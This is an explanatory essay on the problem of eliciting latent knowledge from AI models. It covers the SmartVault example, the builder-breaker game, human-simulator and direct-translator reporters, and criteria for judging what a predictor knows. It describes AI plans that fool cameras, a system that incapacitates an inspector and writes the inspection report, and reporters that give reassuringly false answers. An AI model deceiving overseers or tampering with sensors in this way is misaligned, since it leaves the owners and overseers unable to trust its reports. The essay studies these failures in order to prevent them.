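# Does unclear knowledge make the worst-case game for eliciting latent knowledge ill-posed?

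## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the game used to study it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They ran no experiments and instead studied the problem through a game on paper, in which one player proposes a way of training the model and the other looks for a case in which it fails. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking the questions, which Christiano and colleagues left implicit and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later stated in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The model may observe the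 hidden facts directly or only infer them.

### The SmartVault

ARC's report uses a running example called the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through the camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

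The central part of that system is a trained model called the *predictor*. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault takes those actions. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, and the SmartVault carries out the one whose forecast scores best. Some sequences are too complicated for any human to follow, but the owner can still judge them by their results, or at least by pictures of their results.

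A plan that stops the thief produces footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or one that feeds the camera a recording. The score depends only on the footage, so the search will choose a deceptive plan over one that stops the thief whenever the deceptive plan's footage looks better.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any sensors the owner installs. They add that by then the owner is buying equipment to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself. They treat a human inspector as another sensor, which in the worst case the system defeats by incapacitating the inspector and writing the inspection report.

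Their alternative starts from the fact that the predictor forecasts the footage correctly even when the camera no longer shows the room. If a screen with a picture of the diamond has hung in front of the lens since midnight, a correct forecast of the footage after midnight must somehow depend on the screen. So the predictor seems to "know" about the screen (Christiano and colleagues put the word in quotation marks here), and the owner could simply ask it. The question need not be hard. In the comments on ARC's post announcing the report, Cotra explained that the theft may involve technology no human could understand, as long as a human can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

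### Two reporters that fit the same data

The developers add a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in natural language. Training a reporter requires questions with correct answers, but people cannot supply the answers in the cases that matter most, because in those cases the footage misleads them.

The baseline strategy, which most people would try first, is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. The developers let a weak AI operate the actuators. People can follow its plans from the footage and the list of actions, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for anyone to notice, so the labels are right. The hope is reasonable because the predictor already has to work out what is going on to forecast the footage, and putting the result into words may be the most natural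 way for a reporter to answer.

A reporter that does this is a *direct translator*. It converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* instead gives the answer that a human would give after seeing the forecast footage and the actions. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Among the training examples? |
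|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view of the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera beyond human detection | No | Yes | No |

Let *z* be the predictor's internal computation, *v* the footage and *a* the actions. The direct translator computes a function *f*(*z*), and the human simulator computes a different function, *h*(*v*, *a*). The developers chose only training examples that people answer correctly, so *f*(*z*) = *h*(*v*, *a*) on all of them, and any loss that compares answers with labels gives both reporters the same value. If the labellers sometimes err, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because they consider the problem hard enough without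 them.

They claim only that nothing in the baseline strategy rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. If training does produce it, the reporter is useless for its purpose, because a plan that deceives a human observer then produces a reassuring answer as well as a reassuring picture.

This difficulty extends well beyond the baseline. Using their own formal model, Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no strategy whose feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

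### How a round goes

The game has a *builder*, who proposes training strategies, and a *breaker*, who tries to describe a case in which the builder's strategy fails. In practice one researcher can play both parts. The breaker's case, called a *test case*, is a hypothetical world described only in the details that affect whether the strategy works. The breaker can leave out who is president, for example, but needs to describe how the predictor and the humans who label the data reason.

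Christiano and colleagues mostly model the predictor's reasoning as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depends directly on which, plus a rule giving the probabilities for each variable once the variables that point to it are fixed. They use it as a test case because it is simple enough for everyone to see what the predictor computes and what an honest reporter should do with it, and because a real model could plausibly reason this way at least some of the time.

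A round then has five steps. With the baseline strategy it goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. The predictor makes its forecasts by inference in a very large Bayes net, and the humans understand the world through a different Bayes net of their own.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to yield in this world. It is the direct translator, which works out each variable in the human net from variables in the predictor's net. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator looks through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable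 to match.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could yield instead. It is the human simulator, which takes over nothing from the predictor's net except the footage and the actions, and fills in the rest of the human net by inferring what a human would infer from them.
5. The builder may contest the scenario. The builder can ask for more detail, look for a contradiction, or argue that the strategy would yield the wanted reporter after all. Here the builder has nothing to offer, since the two reporters have the same loss.

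The breaker wins the round, and the builder must propose a new strategy. If the builder's defence had held, the breaker would have needed a new test case.

In ARC's report, the builder next proposes having a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result. The operator knows what happened even when the observers don't, so a reporter that imitates an observer now gets some training examples wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons with human concepts, but far more thoroughly than any human has time for. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of, and the operator used one of them, this reporter will check all hundred and find it. It therefore matches the operator's labels in training, but fails later when the SmartVault uses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that is absent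 from humans' understanding of the world.

Step 5 can also favor the builder, at least for a time. Christiano gives an example in *My research methodology* (2021), an essay on the same procedure. Imitative generalization is a proposal that searches for a model of the world that humans can themselves use to make predictions. In Christiano's first failure story against it, the AI predicted everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. Asking for detail showed that this story was wrong, because the computer running the simulation would have had to simulate itself too. Christiano then rebuilt the story around a model that reasons partly at a coarser level than atoms, but one still unfamiliar to humans, and the difficulty for imitative generalization returned.

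Neither player normally spells out every detail. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, expecting to be able to formalize it if asked. If a vague counterexample turns out to be hard to make precise, they take that as a sign that they have relied too much on intuition.

They hope the game will end in one of two ways. The builder may find a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would be ready for experiments, or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would weaken the intuition that ELK ought to be possible at all. Their report reaches neither outcome. It goes through a series of strategies, including penalties on reporters that are too complex or use too much computation, and the breaker has an answer to each, though some are much less secure than others. ARC has since shifted its attention.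 In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes its current work as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, to predict how they will behave in new situations.

### The worst-case rule

A single test case, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a strategy. In step 5 the builder can object that the breaker's world contradicts itself or known facts, but not that real predictors probably work differently. A Bayes net predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy that fails on one is ruled out.

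The breaker's failure stories deliberately have to meet only a low standard. When asked in the comments on *My research methodology* how compelling a story has to be, Christiano answered that he treats it as basically plausible until someone shows it to be implausible. Christiano and colleagues still set some failures aside, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary methods for discouraging needlessly odd models to deal with it.

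They adopt the rule mainly because they fear a sudden breakdown. A method that keeps human-level AI honest might stop working soon after AI passes that level, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. There may be no clear warning and, if progress is fast, little time to invent another method. They want a strategy that works no matter how large the models become or what the models learn.

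They also think that the worst case may be easier to work on than the realistic one, because it takes less effort to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice. A strategy that has to work everywhere also has to work in toy examples, where people can see what is happening. And researchers can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

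*My research methodology* defends starting with toy examples, which many people find hard to take seriously because no real network will be a tidy Bayes net. Christiano says he knows of no alignment method that works *because* a model is messy. A method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning, and one that works in the simple cases can then be tested on harder ones. This seems a good reason to start with simple cases, but it doesn't show that a method will also work in harder ones, and Christiano doesn't claim that it does.

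The breaker's win over the baseline strategy shows that nobody has a good argument that the strategy would always work, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would fail in practice. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), separates several reasons for assuming the worst, and two of them are easy to confuse here. One is that an opponent may be searching for a hole in a defence, in which case a rare hole is as bad as a common one, because the opponent will find it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, is not such an opponent, so if bad models are rare among those it could produce, it will rarely produce one. The other reason is to find a solution that depends on as few assumptions as possible. A cryptographer designs a code as if someone were reading every message, without believing that someone is, because a code that is secure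 under that assumption will also be secure under milder ones. ARC's rule makes most sense for this second reason.

The rule may be impossible to satisfy. Christiano and colleagues report that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. In *My research methodology* he names the vagueness of the problem as a large reason for doubt, since nobody has said exactly what makes a failure story plausible. He contrasts this with theoretical computer science, where researchers also look for the worst case. There, the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, and a researcher can write down the whole graph and count the steps. A story about an AI system and the world around it never becomes that exact, although he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

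Judging the ELK game is harder than counting steps, because the breaker has to show both that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the predictor knows better. If the SmartVault's predictor is a Bayes net, hardly anyone would dispute that it knows better, because the theft is among its variables and its forecast depends on it. But the worst-case rule lets the breaker choose any predictor that could exist, including one with no part that so clearly represents the theft. Suppose the breaker chooses such a predictor, the diamond is gone, and the reporter says it is safe. The two players might agree about every step of the computation but disagree about whether it amounts to knowing that the diamond is gone. It would then be unclear who has won.

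## What a breaker must show to prove that the predictor knew better

Christiano and colleagues ask the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A false answer from the reporter is not enough to win a round, because the predictor may itself be wrong about the diamond, or the question may have no clear answer. In either case, the training strategy has not failed to elicit something the predictor knew.

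### The three conditions and the standard of success

It is usually easy for the breaker to show that a capable model understands the terms in a question. According to Christiano and colleagues, it is enough for the model to be able to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies those terms. For example, if it can predict whether people would say a diamond is still "in the room" when a thief has pocketed it but not yet left, it has a good grasp of that phrase.

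A wrong answer is usually unambiguously wrong when the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is a central example of that thing. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one is a central example of an undetectable robbery. Replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one with other carbon atoms, over many years, is not a central example, so a breaker who relied on it would start an argument about what counts as the same diamond.

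The last condition is that the model knows its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a typical sign of this knowledge but don't define "knows". The model most likely knows better when it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while claiming that the event did not happen.

An appendix to their report sets out what the builder must deliver. The builder starts with an ordinary model trained to minimise some loss. For the SmartVault, the loss measures how badly the predicted footage matches what the camera later shows. The builder must supply a modified model that can also answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The modified model must be about as fast as the original and about as good at the original task. Above all, when asked a question, it must give an answer A "which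 it does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer A′".

This condition compares two answers and does not require A to be true. If the thief has fooled the predictor as well as the camera, "yes, the diamond is there" is false but allowed, because the model does not know that "no" is better. A model that knew nothing would also satisfy the condition. This is one reason to require that the modified model still do well at the original task, since otherwise the builder could win by making the predictor ignorant. The word "unambiguously" makes the breaker's task harder because, read literally, the condition allows an answer that the model only arguably knows to be worse.

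The appendix treats the predictor and the reporter as a single model, M. Saying that M knew better means that the predictor had computed something that the reporter's answer contradicted.

### Seven criteria and a diamond swapped for a fake

Instead of formally defining knowledge, Christiano and colleagues give seven informal criteria for judging a proposed counterexample. They use a swapped diamond as an example of a clear case, and it shows how the criteria work.

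Suppose the SmartVault carries out a plan in which a mechanical arm lifts the diamond off its pedestal, drops it down a chute to a thief outside, and puts a glass copy in its place, all between two frames of the camera's footage. The predictor is the same kind of Bayes net as in the baseline round, with a variable for each point in space. It correctly predicts that the footage will show a sparkling stone on the pedestal. The owner asks, "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter is a human simulator, so it answers, "Yes."

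The appendix uses *x* for the input, Q for the question, and Z for the fact that Q asks about. Here *x* is the earlier footage and the planned actions, and Z is whether the diamond is in the room. The answer A is "yes" and the better answer A′ is "no". The criteria are as follows.

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both in this case and in all the relevant training examples. The owner is asking where a particular stone is, and the labellers answered the same question about clumsy thefts in plain view.
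2. The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them has to be large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and any vagueness in its definition. Here they are "yes" and "no", and the diamond is well outside the building, not halfway through the door.
3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. A missing diamond normally leaves an empty pedestal, and a jeweller who examined the copy would find glass. People need not understand everything else that affects the footage, such as how the arm moves so fast.
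4. The model understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds and rooms, including in hypothetical cases, and it would answer the question correctly where people can work out the truth, if doing so lowered its loss. A human simulator is well placed to meet this criterion, because it works by predicting what people would conclude. If someone described the swap to the owner and then asked whether the diamond was still in the room, the owner would say no, and the model could predict that.
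5. The fact matters to the task that the model learned in training. The best output "depends on" the fact, and the losses of different outputs would compare very differently if the fact "had been different". When a thief takes the diamond and leaves nothing behind, a forecast of a full pedestal is badly wrong. When nobody takes it, the same forecast is right.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss. In the Bayes net, the feature is the set of variables that record where the diamond is. They follow it from the pedestal into the chute, and the predictor uses them to work out what the camera will see.
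7. On this particular input, the model's output has a significantly lower loss in the real world than in some counterfactual world where A would be the better answer, and it does so because of the same feature. Suppose the arm had gone through the same movements but failed to grip the diamond. The diamond would still be in the room, and the copy would have landed on top of it. A forecast of one neat stone would then have had a high loss.

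The criteria about the question, the two answers and the observable effects help the breaker show that "yes" is plainly wrong. Meeting the criterion about language shows that the model understands the question. The three criteria about the loss must establish that the model knows, and they need more care than the example first suggests.

A convincing fake looks like the diamond, so a predictor that ignored the arm and forecast that the room would look the same would get this footage right without working out anything about the theft. The breaker therefore has to specify that the predictor reached its forecast by working out the swap. Christiano and colleagues build this into their example, in which the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* the plan replaces the real one with a fake.

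The breaker can reasonably specify this, because the predictor has to forecast the results of many plans. In some, the arm takes the diamond and puts nothing back, or puts back something that looks nothing like it. A predictor that ignored the arm would do badly on those plans, so training favours one that tracks what the arm removes and what it leaves behind.

### How much the criteria prove

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the criteria are necessary for knowledge, so the builder cannot defend a strategy merely by pointing out that the breaker's case fails one of them. For example, a predictor might work out the thief's name from the way the thief walks, although the name makes no difference to any footage. This case fails the criteria about the loss, but it would still be natural to say that the predictor knows who the thief is.

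The criteria are not sufficient either. Christiano and colleagues can imagine a breaker describing a case that meets all seven, even though the model intuitively did not know that the other answer was better. The builder would then try to argue convincingly that the model did not know, and humans would make the final judgment. Christiano and colleagues also say they don't know how to define the criteria for an arbitrary situation, or how to test whether they hold.

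They do claim that a case unambiguously meeting all seven is compelling evidence that a strategy is inadequate. The list is something like a list of symptoms for a disease with no laboratory test. A patient with every symptom almost certainly has the disease, but some patients have it with fewer symptoms, and occasionally someone has all of them for another reason.

The list is therefore more useful to the breaker than to the builder. The breaker has a strong case if every criterion is met, as with the swapped diamond, where the predictor's own variables put the diamond in the chute. An unmet criterion gives the builder a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the model was ignorant. The list doesn't settle cases that meet only some of the criteria, and it doesn't specify how much weight each criterion should have.

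### Knowledge as use

Christiano gave a shorter account of knowledge in a reply to the researcher Abram Demski, who had distinguished several levels of knowledge in a post on the same problem. On this account, a model knows the value of X only when it varies its behavior with X to get a lower loss.

This rules out information that is merely present in the model. A reflection in the first seconds of footage might be enough to identify the thief, given a huge amount of computation. If the predictor never does that computation, it does not know who the thief is.

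Under this account, the breaker does not have to show that the model is lying or that it has any beliefs about its own knowledge. A forecast can depend on an estimate of X even if the model cannot recognise this.

Defining knowledge by use may also limit how much work an honest reporter has to do. A reporter that had to state everything that follows from the predictor's internal state might need far more computation than the predictor. Christiano saw some hope that, if the reporter only has to report what the predictor uses, it need not be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the complexity of the human's model of the world. This would help the builder, because the modified model has to run in about the same time as the original.

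The three criteria about the loss express the same idea. The model's task has to depend on the fact, something in its computation has to track the fact, and the tracking has to improve its output, both in general and on the input in question. Christiano's account has no substitute for the other four criteria, which concern the question and the answers. A breaker who relied on the account alone could show that the predictor knew where the diamond was, but would still have to show that the reporter's "yes" was a wrong answer to a question it understood.

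Christiano's account is stricter than the list on one point. The list's criteria are not necessary for knowledge, but Christiano wanted to say that a model knows a fact *only* if it uses the fact. On his account, the predictor that worked out the thief's name and never used it would not know the name, though under the list it might. Christiano called the account informal and said that it was not well defined.

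### The words that would need definitions

In a Bayes net, "depends on" has an exact meaning for the variables inside the net, but the fifth criterion applies the phrase to the diamond itself. In the training examples, a diamond in the room nearly always goes with a sparkling stone on the pedestal, and the camera responds only to light. So someone could argue that the best forecast depends on the sparkle and not on the diamond.

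A feature that tracked only the sparkle would match the diamond's presence in all such examples but not in the swap. The word "robustly" in the sixth criterion is presumably meant to exclude such features. But Christiano and colleagues do not specify how wide a range of situations the correlation must hold across, or how strange those situations may be.

Christiano's phrase "behaves differently" needs the same care. In the swap, the predictor forecasts a sparkling stone, just as it would if nobody had touched the diamond. To see that its behaviour depends on where the diamond is, one has to compare its forecasts across many plans or look at the computation that produced them.

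"If Z had been different" is harder to pin down, because the diamond could have stayed in the room in more than one way. In the example above, the arm fails to grip it and the forecast is badly wrong, so the seventh criterion holds. Suppose instead that a power cut had stopped the arm before it moved. The SmartVault would have issued the same commands, the diamond would be in the room, and "yes" would be the right answer. But the footage would show a sparkling stone on the pedestal, as forecast, so the loss would be no higher than in the real world and the criterion would fail.

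The appendix requires only "some kind of counterfactual", so the breaker can choose the arm that slips. But if any counterfactual were allowed, the test would be too easy to pass. The breaker could choose a world in which the diamond is safe but someone has painted over the lens, and the forecast would have a high loss for a reason unrelated to what the predictor knows about the diamond. The seventh criterion is meant to exclude such choices by requiring that the difference in loss come from the same feature that tracks the diamond. The players can apply it only if they agree on what the difference comes from.

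Christiano and colleagues discuss counterfactuals elsewhere in their report, where they consider how people might use honest answers to guide a powerful AI. They think counterfactuals are relatively easy when an AI compares its own possible actions, and much harder when it reasons about other agents weighing their own options. They find it fairly plausible that the harder kind will remain an open problem for that use even after someone solves ELK.

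Even the easy kind is not enough for the seventh criterion, which requires the breaker to know what the camera would have shown if the SmartVault had issued the same commands and the diamond had stayed. Comparing plans only lets the SmartVault forecast what the camera would show under different commands.

The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a strategy based on a related idea. The strategy uses examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then tests whether that reason also applies to a new case. If it does, it seems plausible that nobody has stolen the diamond. In the swap, the camera shows a stone because the arm put one there, which is not the normal reason. This strategy focuses on why the footage looks as it does instead of what the model knows, but it still requires an account of what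 makes one thing the reason for another.

The phrase "causally responsible" raises that problem inside the model. One natural test of the feature is to replace the values of the variables that track the diamond with values from another occasion, run the predictor again, and see whether its forecasts get worse. But a predictor might track the diamond in two separate ways, each good enough without the other. Replacing the values for either one alone would then leave the forecasts as good as before, and the test would suggest that neither was responsible for the low loss, even though the predictor uses the diamond's location.

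Philosophers know this difficulty from cases in which two assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Interfering with both features together would solve it here, but the players would then need a rule for which features to group. Christiano's phrase "in order to" does not avoid the problem. It most naturally means that training preserved the dependence because the dependence lowered the loss, which is also a causal claim.

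## Counterexamples in which it is unclear what the predictor knows

When a counterexample is less clear-cut than the swapped diamond, the builder can object that it isn't clear the predictor knew better. This objection can rest on any of four problems. The question may have no definite answer. There may be no agreed way to translate the predictor's computation into human terms. The breaker may have left out details that would settle the dispute. Or the players may have every detail and still be unable to say whether the predictor knows. The predictor's knowledge is indeterminate only in this last case, and a builder who confuses it with the others can make the game look vaguer than it is.

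### Questions with no definite answer

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues work through several borderline questions, including a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Their AI describes the world as physical fields that change constantly, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that persist. An overseer asks whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's physics stays the same, but the AI ought to say yes, because humans explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. "Yes" is wrong if someone swapped the chair for an identical one in that minute, but the right answer is less clear if someone replaced it one tiny piece at a time.

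A breaker can often avoid the difficulty by asking a different question. After the piecemeal replacement, it may be unclear whether the chair is still the same chair, but there is a clear reason why it looks the same, which is that someone picked matching pieces. It would be plainly wrong to answer that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

The same change of question helps with a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. But an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. People don't have to settle what a strawberry is to see that the AI's strawberry lacks this history.

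In a harder case, the AI believes that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes it. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern of illness that the overseers use the word to explain. If a terrorist poisoned all ten guests, they would like the AI to say that there was no miasma, though the overseers might well blame miasma again. But the researchers concede that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample. The overseers' theory is not detailed enough to support definite answers, and the researchers regard clarifying it as philosophy rather than machine learning.

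Whether an answer is wrong can depend on how much the human already understands. In another of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged his neurons. The AI may call this chance, since Alice has no better explanation of such choices. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's brain produces the word "Paris", the AI would plainly be wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school. Alice has a definite idea of how people come to know capitals, and Bob's answer didn't come about that way.

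None of these cases gives a reason to doubt what the AI knows. The AI could know the position of every virus at the party, and people would still be no closer to agreeing about miasma. The miasma case fails the first of the seven criteria, which requires an unambiguous question about the real world.

### Questions with no agreed translation

A question can have a definite answer and still be hard to match to anything in the predictor. In the baseline round, matching was easy because the direct translator only had to search the points in space for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot precisely specify what a translation should do in general, or even why they should expect one to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so the translator should go from the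 predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the human's model.

They can start work without a general account, because the breaker can choose cases in which the right translation is obvious. If a strategy worked in all of those cases, they could then look for counterexamples in which "it wasn't even clear what the reporter should do".

Christiano and colleagues' discussion of mismatched models suggests a possible case. They imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, without reference to what individual people believe. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault asks this AI whether the night guard believes the diamond is safe. The guard has a belief, and the AI should be good at predicting what the guard will say, but no part of its computation represents the belief. Several methods of extracting the belief from the AI might give the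 same answers on every example that anyone has checked but different answers elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues worry even more about predictors whose working parts are not recognisable as abstractions of any kind.

It can be unclear how to translate someone's knowledge even when it is clear that they have it. A woman might speak a language that nobody else understands, yet walk straight to the diamond wherever anyone hides it. She obviously knows where it is, even if two dictionaries both fit everything she has ever said about it and linguists can't agree on which is right.

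### Cases that need more detail

A breaker might say only that the diamond was gone and that the predictor correctly forecast a sparkling stone. This counterexample is incomplete because it doesn't explain how the predictor arrived at the forecast, and the builder can ask the breaker for that explanation.

The builder can also ask about the people in the story. If a builder thinks that a Bayes net omits something important about how people learn, Christiano and colleagues allow the builder to demand a test case that includes it. They also consider a breaker who claims that the predictor relies on a fact that human scientists could not discover with reasonable resources. The builder suggests ways to discover it, and the breaker answers "no" to each one. The counterexample would fail if those answers contradicted one another, but Christiano and colleagues don't see how a builder would show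 that they do.

Some of the missing details concern what the predictor's internal states are for. Derek Shiller's *Two challenges for ELK* points out that a model may represent many things that it doesn't believe. To forecast a robbery, it might keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what another very capable AI would conclude from the same sensors. If that imaginary AI agreed with the predictor throughout training, a reporter that had learned to report the imaginary AI's conclusions would do well in training but might give misleading answers later.

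A breaker who finds an internal state that means "the diamond is gone" has not yet shown that the predictor knows it, because the state might record what the thief believes. More detail will usually settle this. Shiller describes a representation that a model doesn't fully believe as one it doesn't straightforwardly rely on to make decisions. This is close to Christiano's view that a model knows what it uses. If changing the state alters only the forecast of what the thief will do next, the state probably records the thief's belief. If the change also alters what the predictor expects to be on the pedestal, the state probably records the predictor's own belief.

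Shiller also imagines a model built like a parliament, with opinions that depend on many specialised sub-agents that have their own beliefs. He compares finding out what this model believes to finding out what the US Senate collectively believes. Asking one well-chosen senator may be a good method, but it could stop working after the next election.

More detail about a predictor's computation may not settle what it knows. Suppose a predictor averages the forecasts of ten smaller models. In the swap, all ten forecast a sparkling stone, but some do so because they modeled the diamond going into the chute and the copy taking its place, and the others because they left the arm out of their calculations. If nine modeled the swap, most people would say that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. If only one did, they might say that a part of the predictor knows. If five did, there may be no right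 answer, even given a complete record of what all ten computed.

### When a full description leaves knowledge open

A full description of a predictor would include its parameters, every value it computed on the input, how it was trained to compute those values, and what actually happened in the room. Such a description can settle whether the predictor knows something, even if its billions of numbers would take too much effort for anyone to work through. So if players simply can't tell whether a predictor knows something, that doesn't show that its knowledge is indeterminate. To show that, they would have to agree about what the predictor computed, what it used and what else it could easily have worked out, and still disagree about whether it knew.

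Abram Demski's post on levels of knowledge, to which Christiano was replying, contains three examples that suggest different meanings of "know". In the first, a predictor knows how a line of dominoes stands. If it "knows" whatever anyone could infer from its internal state, then it also knows how the dominoes will fall, however long and branching the line. Demski thinks the predictor can't realistically be said to know nearly that much.

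In his second example, someone owns a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. In a practical sense, the owner knows how to write SuperSort even before opening the book, because if someone asked for faster code, the owner would look it up. An encrypted copy would contain the same information, but the owner couldn't use it and would have to try something else.

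Finally, Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny water-demons but makes exactly the same predictions as a chemist. In a sense this person knows the chemistry, since a very similar person could answer questions as a chemist does with hardly any extra computation. But the actual believer would sincerely answer that water is made of demons, and has no idea that a better answer is available.

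People usually say that someone knows a fact when it guides what they do and they could readily state it if asked. These two conditions normally go together, so nobody has to decide which matters more. However, the believer in demons is guided by the chemistry but will not state it, and the owner of the readable book can readily find the algorithm but may never have used it.

A formal model can remove such cases by assumption. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. They assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that every agent makes optimal use of its model. Under these assumptions the dominoes pose no problem, because if the way they fall is among the variables, the agent has a best guess about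 it, however much computation that guess takes. Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

### Four predictors and one missing diamond

Without that last assumption, the amount of computation needed to answer a question matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. In a new version of the swap, the arm puts the glass copy on the pedestal, carries the diamond behind a cabinet where the camera can't see it, and lets go of it over the mouth of the chute. The diamond slides out of the building. The owner asks whether it is still in the room, and the reporter says yes. Four predictors would all correctly forecast the footage, which shows one sparkling stone on the pedestal.

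- *Tracker* follows every object, including the diamond on its way down the chute, and uses their positions to work out what the camera will see.
- *Fragments* works out where a hidden object has gone only when the footage depends on it. In some plans the arm comes back for things it left behind the cabinet, and then Fragments does the work. In this plan the arm doesn't come back. Fragments has computed where the arm lets go, and its map of the building includes the chute, but it never puts the two together.
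- *Shortcut* has learned a rule that leads straight from the commands to the pictures, without working out where anything is. Its inputs and parameters contain enough information to settle where the diamond ends up, but only through a simulation that takes a billion times as much computation as the forecast.
- *Ciphertext* uses a similar rule and has too little information about the building for any simulation. But its sensor data include the arm's log, which records in encrypted form that the diamond went down the chute. It doesn't have the key.

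| Predictor | Does this forecast use the fact that the diamond has left the room? | Extra computation needed to obtain the fact | Does it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Yes | None | Yes |
| Fragments | No | A thousandth of a forecast | Disputable |
| Shortcut | No | A billion forecasts | Probably not |
| Ciphertext | No | Up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses at the key | No |

Tracker meets all seven criteria, as the predictor in the original swap did.

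Fragments is the first case in which it is unclear whether the predictor knows that the diamond has left the room. Someone who has just posted a letter to Lyon knows that it is going to France, even if they haven't thought about it. By that standard, the predictor in Fragments knows that the diamond has left the room. On Christiano's account it doesn't, because it didn't use that fact to make this forecast.

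Fragments fails only the seventh criterion, which concerns the loss on this particular input. If the arm had failed to grip the diamond, Fragments' forecast would have been wrong, just as Tracker's would. Fragments was right that the diamond had left the pedestal, but nothing it computed on this input tracks whether the diamond had also left the room. The two more general criteria about the loss still hold, because in other plans Fragments does work out where hidden objects go, and forecasts better as a result. One unmet criterion isn't enough for the builder to win the round, though. The wording of the question also matters, because Fragments would clearly have known the answer if the owner had asked whether the diamond was still on its pedestal.

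It is natural to say that Fragments knows when the missing step takes a thousandth as much computation as a forecast. If the step took as much computation as ten forecasts, or ten thousand, more people would say that Fragments could find out, which is different from knowing. There is no obvious amount of computation at which knowing becomes being able to find out.

Shiller raises a related difficulty for the reporter. Some of what a model believes may be only implicit in what it represents, so the reporter has to interpret, much as people watching a film work out how much time has passed between two scenes. But a student who has skipped several chapters of a novel also works out what must have happened in them, and the result is not a report of the book. A reporter that completed Fragments' missing step would resemble the film audience, while one that spent a billion forecasts' worth of computation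 on Shortcut would be supplying the missing content itself, like the student. Shiller sees no obvious way to draw this line for a system that nobody understands.

If one forecast takes a second, Shortcut's simulation takes about 32 years. Shortcut also fails the criteria earlier than Fragments does. It has internal features that track whether a sparkling stone will appear on the pedestal, but none that differ between the diamond and the copy, so it fails the sixth criterion as well as the seventh. A builder might doubt that any predictor could forecast so well while distinguishing so little.

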